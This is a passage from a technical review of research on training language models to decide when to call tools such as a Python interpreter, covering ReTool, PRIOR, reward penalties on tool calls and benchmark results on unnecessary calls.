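*DEEPPLANNER* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arrangement for web research, in which the model had to write a plan in the first round but could revise it as results came in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored 64.4% across seven question sets, against 63.4% for a comparable system with no required plan. The two systems had different amounts of training, so the one-point difference is weak evidence for planning. The model's next-word predictions were also much less certain while it was writing plans than while it was carrying them out, as one would expect if it has to plan before seeing any results.

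Some of the lessons about planning should hold for mathematics. Many steps need only a value from an earlier step, and a Python variable can pass that value along without the model reading it. A program can also handle branches planned in advance. In the Fibonacci problem, one program could have searched for the repeating pair of remainders and used the period it found, without the model reading the list. The token savings would probably be smaller, though, because a Python interpreter needs only a short description and mathematical attempts often make just one or two calls, which leaves less repeated text to cut.

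Replanning only after a failure suits ToRA's problems much less well. A database tool that can't find a field usually returns nothing, which is easy to detect, but most of ToRA's failures came with no error message. In the problem about two squares that differ by 133, the first program returned an unsolved expression without an error, so the system would have continued its plan with a useless result.

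Checking results against expectations could catch some of these cases. A model counting arrangements could state beforehand that the answer must be a positive whole number, which would have exposed the derivation that gave 75.625. But a model often runs a calculation because it can't predict the result. In that case, the method of Zhu and colleagues would skip the check and make the model read the output before doing anything else. This applies most strongly to exploration, where the next call depends on the pattern the model finds.

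## Training on the final answer alone: ReTool and PRIOR

Wei and colleagues rewarded their planners for reproducing reference plans. A reward based only on the final answer needs no reference plan. If tool calls help, attempts that contain them succeed more often, and training makes such attempts more common. The model should then learn when a call is worth making.

### How ReTool trains the loop

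The best-known version of this method, *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), dates from 2025. The researchers first had the model imitate examples, because a model that never writes code can't discover that code helps. To make the examples, they took worked solutions in text and prompted for versions that replaced each manual calculation with a program and its output but left the rest of the reasoning unchanged, including failed attempts. They discarded any rewritten solution with a wrong answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an older Alibaba model, on the rest.

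Reinforcement learning followed, with the interpreter running during every attempt. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. As is usual in this kind of training, the updates skipped the interpreter's output, a step known as *masking*. Suppose a program prints 610 and the attempt succeeds. Without masking, the update would also make the model more likely to write "610" itself after that program, which would train it to guess results instead of waiting for them. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that merely runs, because a model could get that reward without solving the problem.

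The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved, averaged over 32 runs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Reinforcement learning in text, no tool | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples with code, then reinforcement learning (ReTool) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

ReTool beat the text-only version by 27.0 points on AIME 2024 and 12.6 on AIME 2025, and took 400 training steps compared with 1,080. Reinforcement learning on top of the examples added 26.1 and 14.8 points on the same two tests. The text-only baseline may be weak, though. Feng and colleagues also report 47.0% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a text-only model of the same size, and ReTool's lead over that model is 20 points. On MATH that model scored 94.3% and ReTool 93.1%, so the tool's advantage was limited to the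 harder problems.

### Did the model learn when to call?

Feng and colleagues conclude that ReTool learned when and how to call the interpreter. They support this with several changes that they tracked during training:

- The share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%.
- The average amount of code per response grew almost fivefold.
- The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.
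- Code began earlier in the response.

The evidence that the model learned to call code earlier is thin. ReTool divides the position where code starts by the length of the response, and its plot covers only the range from 0.52 to 0.62, so the shift was at most about a tenth of a response. Longer programs can produce part of that shift. If code starts at token 3,000 of 5,000, the measure is 0.60. If the program then grows by 500 tokens, the measure falls to about 0.55, although the code still starts at token 3,000. Earlier calls are also not necessarily better, since Lin and Xu's ASPO moved the first call much earlier without a measurable gain in accuracy.

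Code repair also changed during training. In one AIME problem about coins, the model called a function named "greedy" that its script did not define. After receiving the error, it wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", supplied the missing definition and reached the correct answer, 610. Feng and colleagues call this ability emergent because no training example showed code being repaired, but the examples kept the failed attempts in the original reasoning, so the model had seen examples of noticing a mistake and trying again. The researchers counted repairs by looking for words such as "oops" and "wait" between a failed program and the next one, whether or not the repair worked. The frequency peaked early in training and then fell, which they attribute to the model writing fewer faulty programs.

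The model writes code in 98% of its responses after reinforcement learning, so it is not clear that it has learned to be selective. Feng and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, whether each piece of code helped to solve its problem. Claude judged 406 of 471 pieces (86.2%) helpful before reinforcement learning and 4,468 of 5,010 (89.2%) afterwards. The 3-point rise could be chance, since the first sample had only 471 pieces. The number of unhelpful pieces grew from 65 to 542.

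One of Feng and colleagues' examples contains a call that the model could have skipped. The task is to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. Before training, the model reasoned in text and chose 5,624. After training, its first program computed the remainders of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 on division by 7, and a later one searched the digits from 9 downwards and found the correct answer, 5,694. They use the case to illustrate errors in long manual calculations, but 5,624 does have the required property. The text reasoning missed that the 2 can be replaced with a 9, which leaves the same remainder. The search helped by covering every case, and it needed only one call.

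The AIME table compares a model that has an interpreter with one that doesn't, so it shows that the interpreter helps after training. Testing the claim about timing would require comparing attempts that call the tool with attempts that don't, on the same questions, but ReTool's final model used code in almost every attempt.

### A fuller recipe from 2026

Cheng and colleagues' recipe, published in May 2026, keeps both stages and again rewards only the final answer. They used a persistent interpreter, which let the model build on earlier calls. In a necklace problem that their trained model solved correctly, one call stored all 2,206 valid colourings and the next grouped them into 88 distinct necklaces without rebuilding the list. The model had already reached 88 after its second call, and it used its other seven calls for this and other checks.

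Much of the recipe concerns which examples to imitate. Cheng and colleagues compared two teacher models that both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 but used code differently. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote short pieces of code, averaging 137 tokens, and reused earlier results. MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs of 325 tokens and used the tool on only 66.4% of problems. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. The student of GPT-OSS-120B made 29.3 calls and wrote 37,200 tokens per attempt, while the other made 1.2 calls and wrote 68,300 tokens. The first student was also more accurate. Cheng and colleagues reason that a small model can write short programs more reliably than long ones.

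Training only on examples that contain tool use can damage a model's reasoning in text. After such training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It wrote Python code with no interpreter to run it, made up the output and reasoned from that. In one attempt it repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens. Adding text-only solutions to the training examples raised the score to 49.0%.

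The length of the imitation stage also affected the reinforcement learning that followed. Cheng and colleagues started this stage on the 30-billion-parameter model from checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Training collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints, even though the 16-pass model had a higher single-attempt score than the 8-pass model. They suspect that the longer imitation training had taught the 16-pass model the teacher's quirks.

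They tested the final models with and without Python, which Feng and colleagues did not do. The table gives scores in percent for the 30-billion-parameter model. HMMT is a competition for secondary-school students, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers.

| Test set | Untrained, no tool | Trained, no tool | Trained, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
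| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |

On BeyondAIME the model gained 16.6 points, 5.1 without any tool and another 11.5 from access to Python. Before training, the same access had lowered its score by 8 points. The recipe therefore taught the model to benefit from the tool, though it isn't clear from the averages whether this came from better timing, better code or better reading of the output. Training lowered the smaller model's AIME 2025 score without the tool from 82.5% to 79.2%, but the trained model scored 96.7% with it.

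### How strong models use tools in late 2026

Reasoning between calls is now standard in commercial models. According to *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude evaluates each tool result before deciding its next step, with no special setting. Developers can't turn this reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.1 (system card dated September 1, 2026), and the model decides when and how much to think, according to Anthropic's *migration guide*.

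How often the model uses tools still depends on the developer's settings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* notes that the model calls search and retrieval tools less often at low *effort*, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a request. Between calls, the model writes short notes on what it has found and what it will do next. These documents are developer guides, so they describe the loop without measuring what the reasoning between calls contributes.

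### PRIOR: same accuracy, different tool use

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares calling tools with not calling them, which ReTool does not do. It studies why a model that learns to use tools by imitation sometimes stops using them during reinforcement learning. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads both images and text. It has one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python but has no access to the image.

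Hu and colleagues built three sets of 2,000 examples. In each, 1,500 examples used a tool and the same 500 did not. The tool-using examples contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second and at least four in the third. The average length was similar, at about 800 to 930 tokens, so the examples with more calls had less room for reasoning before each one. The models trained on each set then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer. Hu and colleagues tested the models on 6,431 questions about charts, diagrams, photographs and mathematics. Except in the second column, the table gives percentages before and after reinforcement learning.

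| Calls per example | Reasoning tokens before each call | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy with tools removed | Attempts using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 59.3 → 67.7 | 59.7 → 67.7 | 67.7 → 75.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 302 | 47.4 → 67.7 | 62.1 → 70.6 | 58.5 → 20.8 |
| 4 or more | 161 | 43.5 → 66.2 | 63.5 → 68.9 | 50.6 → 5.4 |

The three models finished within 1.5 points of one another with tools, but one used a tool in three quarters of its attempts and another in about one in twenty. Imitating examples with many tool calls had taught the model in the last row to use tools in a way that hurt its score. After that stage, it scored 20 points lower with tools than without them, and most of its later recovery came as it stopped calling them.

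Frequent tool use also did not indicate that the tools were helping. The model in the first row called tools in 75% of its attempts and scored the same when Hu and colleagues removed them. A model working without tools had the highest score in the table, 70.6%.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the model reasons too little before each call. With 161 tokens, it may not work out what it needs from the tool. In one of their cases, a question about revenue in a chart, the model trained on many-call examples mistook 4G revenue (540) for the year's total, so its program divided by the wrong number. A model trained on examples with longer pre-call reasoning first added the revenue from all four generations of technology to get 815, and the same kind of program then gave the correct 92.02%.

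The three sets can't establish this by themselves, because the number of calls and the reasoning before each call change together.

### An equation for the share of attempts that use tools

Hu and colleagues also derived how an outcome-only reward should change tool use. Take one question and all the attempts the model might make at it. Let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts, and D the accuracy of the attempts that use none. Overall accuracy is then:

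A = I × C + (1 − I) × D

In their idealised version of reinforcement learning, an attempt's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward (1 or 0) minus A. The tool-using attempts have an average reward of C, so together they grow at the rate C − A:

I′ = I × (C − A)

Here I′ is the speed at which the share changes. Substituting the formula for A gives C − A = (1 − I) × (C − D), and therefore:

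I′ = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Tool use rises when attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one, and falls when they succeed less often. It changes fastest when half the attempts use a tool. If no attempt uses a tool, I′ is zero, so training can't bring tool use back.

Suppose 60 of 100 attempts use a tool and 24 of those 60 are correct, as are 24 of the 40 that don't use one. Then C is 40%, D is 60% and A is 48%. Each correct attempt grows at the rate 0.52 and each wrong one shrinks at the rate 0.48, so the total change for the tool-using attempts is 24 × 0.52 − 36 × 0.48 = −4.8. The equation gives the same result, 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.048, which is a loss of 4.8 percentage points per unit of training time.

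Meanwhile, accuracy rises within both groups, so a model can get better at using a tool while using it less. Once training has doubled the weight of every correct attempt relative to every wrong one, the tool-using group has a total weight of 84 and the other group has 64. Tool use has fallen from 60% to 57%, while accuracy with the tool has risen from 40% to 57%.

C and D compare attempts by the same model when tools are available and it chooses whether to call them. They differ from the two accuracy columns in the table of results, which come from running a model with tools available and then with tools removed.

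The equation predicts the direction of change better than its size. In the example, tool use can't drop below 50% however long training lasts, because half of the initially correct attempts used a tool and training never favors the other correct attempts over those. The model trained on four or more calls started with 43.5% accuracy and 50.6% tool use. By a similar rough calculation, its tool use could fall to 5.4% only if its initial accuracy was below 5% with a tool and above 83% without one, which is unlikely for a model that scored 63.5% with tools removed. The equation probably underestimates the drop because it treats each question separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Once the model learns to answer some questions directly, it may answer all of them that way.

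### Keeping the examples with more reasoning before each call

To test the role of pre-call reasoning, Hu and colleagues returned to the examples with at least four calls and kept the tool-using ones with the longest average reasoning before each call. The smaller set had 320 examples, 80 of them without tools, and about a quarter as much text as the original. They trained on it four times, so that the model saw roughly as much text as before, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Average pre-call reasoning rose from 161 tokens to 263.

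| Examples from the set with four or more calls | Final accuracy with tools (%) |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24 |
| 320 with the longest pre-call reasoning | 69.75 |
| 320 at random, same mix of tools | 66.67 |
| Random, with matched sources, call counts and lengths | 68.39 |
| A quarter of the text, chosen for most reasoning in total | 65.15 |
| 720 with the longest pre-call reasoning | 67.92 |
| The same 720, with the middle of each pre-call passage deleted | 65.85 |

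Training on the selected examples beat training on the full set by 3.5 points. The first random control did little better than the full set, so repeating a small set of examples doesn't explain the gain. The second control, which matched the selected examples in source, tool, number of calls and total length, accounted for 2.2 of the 3.5 points. The remaining 1.4 points are the best estimate of what the ranking added, but they come from one training run of each kind. When Hu and colleagues repeated the full-set training with three random seeds, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the specific effect of pre-call reasoning is uncertain. Matching total length probably gave the control longer pre-call reasoning too, which would make 1.4 points an underestimate.

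The advantage over the full set is better supported. Across the three seeds, the selected examples averaged 69.6% and the full set 67.5%. The selected examples also led by 1.7 points with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B.

Deleting the middle of each pre-call passage lowered the score by 2.1 points, even though this version got twice as many passes through the examples. This suggests that the content of the reasoning helps, but the cuts also left disjointed text, which could itself have lowered the score.

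Hu and colleagues then ran the models without tools. The full-set model and the selected-example model scored almost the same, 68.9% and 68.6%. Giving them tools lowered the first model's score by 2.7 points and raised the second's by 1.2. Tool calls can't account for all of these changes. On the chart questions, access to tools raised the second model's score by 1.0 point, but it used a tool on only 0.6% of them. At least 0.4 points must have come from questions it answered without a call, perhaps because the prompt describing the tools changed its answers.

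In a separate assessment by GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, the clearest improvement was in how the trained model used Python's output. On one set of mathematical questions with images, the model correctly used 71.3% of successful outputs after training on the selected examples, compared with 41.9% after training on the full set. On another question set, the figures were 84.2% and 58.5%. The decision to make a first call improved on one question set and worsened on the other. Most of the first-call figures are consistent with samples of only 32 attempts, so they are weak evidence on whether longer reasoning before a call teaches a model when to call.

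### Why other training runs kept their calls

Other studies on images also found that rewarding only the final answer can reduce tool use. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), tool use fell towards zero while accuracy rose, but a model trained without tools from the start ended up less accurate. Rewarding tool use directly kept it high and improved accuracy only slightly. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that training with an image-enlarging tool reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it produced new correct answers.

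In mathematics, tool use often increases instead. Calls rose to about one per attempt in *Learning to Use Tools*, and Zeng and colleagues saw tool rounds grow from 2.2 to 6.8 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The equation allows both results, because Python is more likely to make C exceed D on a long calculation than on a question about an image it can't access.

*ASTER* is harder to reconcile with PRIOR, since its best training examples were the ones with the most calls. It trained a 4-billion-parameter thinking model on mathematical examples with at most one call, at most five, or at least nine, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. On AIME 2025, the model trained on 4,000 examples with at least nine calls scored highest, and the one trained on 22,000 examples with at most one call scored lowest. As in PRIOR, imitating tool use lowered accuracy at first. The main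 ASTER model fell from 72.7% on AIME 2025 using text alone to 54.6% with tools, but it then rose to 85.0% and continued to call tools.

Hu and colleagues point out that *ASTER* did not match the amount of text between its groups, so its examples with many calls did not necessarily have short reasoning before each one. The limits on each attempt may also explain some of the difference. PRIOR allowed eight calls and 8,192 tokens, and before reinforcement learning its many-call model averaged 5.6 calls when it used a tool. Some of those attempts may have hit one of these limits before reaching an answer, which would lower C however good the reasoning was. *ASTER* allowed up to 50 calls. A model trained with a limit of 10 reached 77.7% with 256 calls available at test time, compared with 83.0% for the model trained with 50.

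PRIOR's reinforcement learning was also short, at 32 updates, and so missed a later reversal in tool use. When Hu and colleagues extended it to 64, the full-set model's tool use fell to 0.12%, but the selected-example model's rose from 5.2% to 19.1%.

The model's ability without tools probably matters as well. *ASTER* tried ReTool's examples, most of which contain one or two calls, and found that tool use rose briefly and then fell. In ReTool's run, the number of code snippets grew more than tenfold. ReTool's model had solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 before training, while the thinking model in *ASTER* could already solve 76.7% without tools, so a few short calls had little chance of improving its score.

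## Calls the model did not need

A model that reliably solves a problem in text gains little from calling Python on it, and the call still takes time and compute. Zeng and colleagues measured how often models make such calls and whether accuracy suffers. They tested 16 models on GSM8K, including commercial systems, open models and models trained with ReTool's method or similar ones:

1. The model answers each problem eight times with no tool.
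2. If at least half of those answers are correct, the problem counts as simple for that model. Otherwise it counts as complex.
3. The model answers each problem eight more times with a Python interpreter available, and chooses whether to call it.

The table shows accuracy in percent, first without the tool and then with it, and the average number of calls per attempt. The last column combines the two groups, weighted by size.

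| Model | Simple problems | Calls | Complex problems | Calls | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.28 → 95.01 | 0.10 | 11.22 → 17.03 | 0.20 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 97.97 → 86.48 | 0.86 | 11.91 → 62.86 | 0.88 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.29 → 94.18 | 0.98 | 9.01 → 20.06 | 1.26 | 96.3 → 91.8 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.08 → 91.79 | 3.09 | 12.99 → 12.24 | 2.90 | 94.9 → 88.8 |
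| Qwen3-8B | 99.22 → 97.60 | 0.56 | 8.06 → 10.28 | 0.92 | 96.1 → 94.6 |

All five models lost accuracy on simple problems when they had the tool, and four gained accuracy on complex ones. The number of calls differed little between the two kinds of problem. Gemini 3 called Python 0.86 times per attempt on simple problems and 0.88 times on complex ones, while GPT-5.2 called it 0.10 and 0.20 times.

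### Sorting and scoring with the same attempts

Some of this pattern would appear even if the tool did nothing, because the same eight attempts are used both to sort the problems and to set the baseline score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any attempt. By luck, it will get at least four of eight attempts right on about 637 of them. Those problems form the simple group and average 60.7%, while the other 363 average 31.2%.

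Suppose the model gets a tool that has no effect and makes eight new attempts. Both groups score about 50%, so the tool appears to lower scores by 10.7 points on simple problems and raise them by 18.8 on complex ones.

Combining the groups removes this distortion. GPT-5.2's loss shrinks only from 4.3 points to 3.8, so little of it is due to luck in the sorting. Gemini 3 gains 51 points on 196 complex problems and loses 11.5 on 1,123 simple ones, for an average loss of 2.2 points across all the problems.

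Luck can't explain all of Gemini 3's gain, since a model with a 63% chance of success would very rarely score 12% over eight attempts. But the complex problems may not have been hard, because Gemini 3 is too strong to fail most of 196 grade-school problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 36.4% on the whole set without a tool, while GPT-4, a much older model, had reached 97.2% by writing programs. Failed requests or answers in an unexpected format seem more likely than difficulty to have caused the low scores. If so, some of the gain came from fixing those failures rather than from Python.

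In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues rated the difficulty of each problem in a mixture of GSM8K and AIME from 1,024 attempts without a tool. The standard error of such a rating is at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for eight attempts, so chance has little effect on how the problems are sorted. Tools still helped most on problems of medium difficulty, and the largest gains for Qwen3-8B and ReTool-32B were on problems the model solved in 20% to 40% of attempts without help. On problems Qwen3-8B solved more than about 80% of the time without help, access to Python lowered its accuracy.

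### When the only tool is irrelevant

Zeng and colleagues also ran a test in which none of the available tools could help with the question. A model passed if it replied in text or explained that the tool did not fit, and failed if it made a call. Top commercial models passed 80.2% of the time and open models 62.5%.

This scoring gives full credit to a model that avoids the tool but never answers the question. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, scored the answers instead. They wrote 500 questions that models can answer from memory, spread over ten subjects, and paired each subject with a tool that could not supply the answers. One question asks for the euro's currency code while a currency converter is available. Six models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool, but 63.5% when the unneeded tool was present.

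Many of these failures involved no call. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it used the tool in only 7.8% of trials. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B, which called the tool in 76.0% of trials, fell from 94.8% to 38.0%. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected. Median accuracy was lowest, at 37%, on indefinite integration, where the available tool computed definite integrals. A tool closely related to the question therefore seems more likely to keep a model from answering it.

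The same effect may account for some of the losses in mathematics, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra text that calls add. On the 13 AIME problems that were simple for DeepSeek-R1, offering Python lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 66.4%, but the model averaged 0.13 calls per attempt. At most 13% of attempts can have contained a call, so calls can account for at most 13 of the 24 points lost. Chance in which problems were classed as simple probably accounts for a few more. The rest may come from the tool's presence in the prompt or from another difference between the two runs.

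### Does the model misjudge what it can do?

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes of unnecessary calls. The first is that models underestimate their own ability. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without help, yet it often made no call on problems it almost never solved.

These results show that a model's tool calls do not match its ability, but not why. A model might hold usable information about its ability and fail to act on it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked for that information in four small models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a question. They had each model try 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed it even once. They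 then offered the calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The table gives percentages of all problems.

| Model | Called without need | Needed but not called | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |

Only Qwen3-8B erred mainly by calling tools too often. The other three models more often skipped calls they needed, although a call counts as needed if the model fails even once in ten attempts without it. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so some of the skipped calls would have made little difference.

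Cheng, Fan and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers on a model's activations, one to predict whether the model needed the calculator and the other to predict whether it would call it. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic. In most mismatches between need and action, the first classifier was right about the need. The researchers conclude that the activations encode whether the model needs a tool, but that the model doesn't act on this information.

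The experiment does not establish that the model assesses its own ability. Longer numbers make arithmetic harder, and a model's activations reflect the length of the numbers, so a classifier could use that information to predict when the model needs a tool. The need for a tool was also harder to predict from the activations on factual questions, where the wording gives fewer clues to difficulty.

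The classifier is still useful. When it forced or blocked calls on new arithmetic problems, the mismatch between the calls and the need labels fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the answers.

### A reward with no cost for calls

The second proposed cause is the outcome-only reward. Zeng and colleagues write the condition for a worthwhile call as:

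P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × extra cost

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight given to cost. Outcome-only training sets λ to zero, so a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of success only from 99.00% to 99.01%. PRIOR's equation for the share of attempts that use a tool also has no cost term.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with ReTool's method. The 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds comes from this experiment, but they measured it on AIME, where extra rounds may be useful. The 32-billion-parameter model became more selective by the end of training, with its calls per problem falling from 1.0 to 0.5 on GSM8K and rising from 1.4 to 3.2 on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model increased its calls on both. Outcome-only rewards therefore allow unnecessary calls but do not always produce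 them.

Training can also reinforce the wrong reason for calling a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), the training data contained misleading cues associated with search. Agents learned to search the web on mathematical problems that needed code, and the rate of such searches rose by up to 39.2%. Adding a reward based on whether the tool was necessary removed the effect. Placing cues associated with code in the mathematical training examples led to few unnecessary Python calls on factual questions.

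*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) adds that current methods for strengthening reasoning also increase tool hallucination, including calls made when no suitable tool exists.

### Training the model to call less

Zeng and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause. For misjudged ability they used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. The preferred response made at most one call, and the other made many. After this training, ReTool-32B used 82.8% fewer turns and gained about 3 points in accuracy, while Qwen3-8B used only 22.7% fewer turns and gained about 1 point.

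The larger cut in tool calls came mainly from easy problems. ReTool-32B's calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on AIME 2025. The method does not always improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, a loss equal to three of the 30 problems.

For the outcome-only reward, the researchers subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, so a correct attempt with three calls received 0.85 instead of 1. They raised the number of attempts per problem to 32 and gave the full reward to the correct attempt with the fewest calls. Averaged over three test sets, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 (66.7%) for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 (60.7%) for the 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points for the larger one.

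A uniform charge makes a call equally expensive on easy and hard problems. EAPO, from Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, charges more on easy ones. It samples 16 attempts at each question and forbids tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the model can manage alone. It then multiplies the reward for each attempt by:

d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. Suppose a correct attempt used two extra calls. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, d is 0.125 and this attempt keeps 24% of its reward. If only two were correct, d is 0.875 and it keeps 89%.

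*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalises tool calls only in correct attempts, and only when fewer than 80% of the attempts at a problem fail. Like Lin and Xu's ASPO, it calculates the advantage for correctness first and limits how much the adjustment for tool calls can subtract from it, so that training doesn't discourage correct answers. A correct attempt with an advantage of 1.29 keeps an advantage of at least about 0.14, ignoring a small constant in the limit.

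All three reward methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares each with its own baseline, which was trained on an outcome-based reward with no penalty for tool calls.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calls | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' balanced reward | 92.3 → 92.4 | 2.2 → 0.3 | 40.0 → 35.8 | 4.5 → 2.3 |
| EAPO | 90.8 → 92.0 | 1.08 → 1.01 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
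| AdaTIR | 91.0 → 92.8 | 0.83 → 0.02 | 33.8 → 37.1 | 2.02 → 1.45 |

AdaTIR almost eliminated calls on grade-school problems without losing accuracy, and the balanced reward came close. EAPO still made about one call per problem. Its tool-free attempts used a prompt that prohibited tools, so the model may have learned to work without them mainly when told to. EAPO reduced calls mostly on questions that require searching, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08 and answer quality improved.

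On AIME 2024, accuracy differs by at most two problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. But AdaTIR also scored 4.8 points above its baseline on this test when the harness blocked every call. Discouraging calls seems to have given the model more practice at solving problems in text.

AdaTIR defines easy problems broadly. With 16 attempts, the penalty applies once four are correct, so it covers problems that the model gets wrong three times out of four. This may be why accuracy on AMC 2023, another competition set, fell from 74.7% to 72.3% as calls fell from 1.44 to 1.02.

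Fang and Sun also report a large advantage over OTC, an earlier method with a uniform penalty. They allowed AdaTIR one call but used published OTC results that allowed three, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalties. A better test compares AdaTIR with and without its limit on the penalty. Without the limit, it made 0.27 calls per problem on AIME 2025 and scored 20.0%, compared with 0.70 calls and 26.7% for the full method.

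Penalties can also teach a model to make too few calls. Chen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, argue that research on overuse has neglected this risk. Their method, Tool-Light, trains the model to prefer correct attempts with few calls on easy questions. On hard questions, later training rounds teach it to prefer the longest correct attempt over the shortest wrong one.

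### Changing the prompt instead

Adding an instruction is easier than training a model. Paturi and colleagues told the models that tools are optional and do not limit the questions they may answer. The instruction raised average accuracy on questions that didn't need the tool from 63.5% to 88.0%. They describe it as one sentence, but the printed version has four.

The instruction also discouraged some useful calls. On questions that needed the tool, GPT-OSS 20B's call rate fell from 94.4% to 72.4% and its accuracy from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these questions fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, although it called the tool as often as before. But Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, which raised the average for the six models even though four of them got worse.

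Prompts that only discourage tool use are less selective. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that they reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and lowered accuracy most on the hard ones. Asking a model to reason before acting could also lower accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described a tool call but never wrote a valid one. Longer reasoning before a call had helped in PRIOR, but there the model learned it from examples that ended in working calls.

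### When a call is worth making

Counting calls can't settle whether a particular call was worthwhile. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide that judgement into three parts:

- *Necessity*: the model's score without the tool falls below an acceptable level.
- *Utility*: the score with the tool minus the score without it.
- *Affordability*: the utility is greater than the cost of the call. If the budget allows only K calls, they should go to the K questions with the largest positive utility.

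A model that already scores 100% can't gain from a tool, so necessity sets a ceiling on utility. But a model that badly needs help may still gain little. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Chance without tool | Chance with tool | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |

The model needs a call most on C, but if it can make only one, it should make it on B. If calls carry no penalty, it should make one on each of B and C. If each call is penalized by 0.15 of a correct answer, it should make one only on B. The call on A is harmful whatever the penalty.

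Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2-3B called a calculator on 97% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with large numbers, and solved 2%. When a budget limited it to calling the calculator on 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. The model needed help with the arithmetic but could not use the calculator well enough to benefit.

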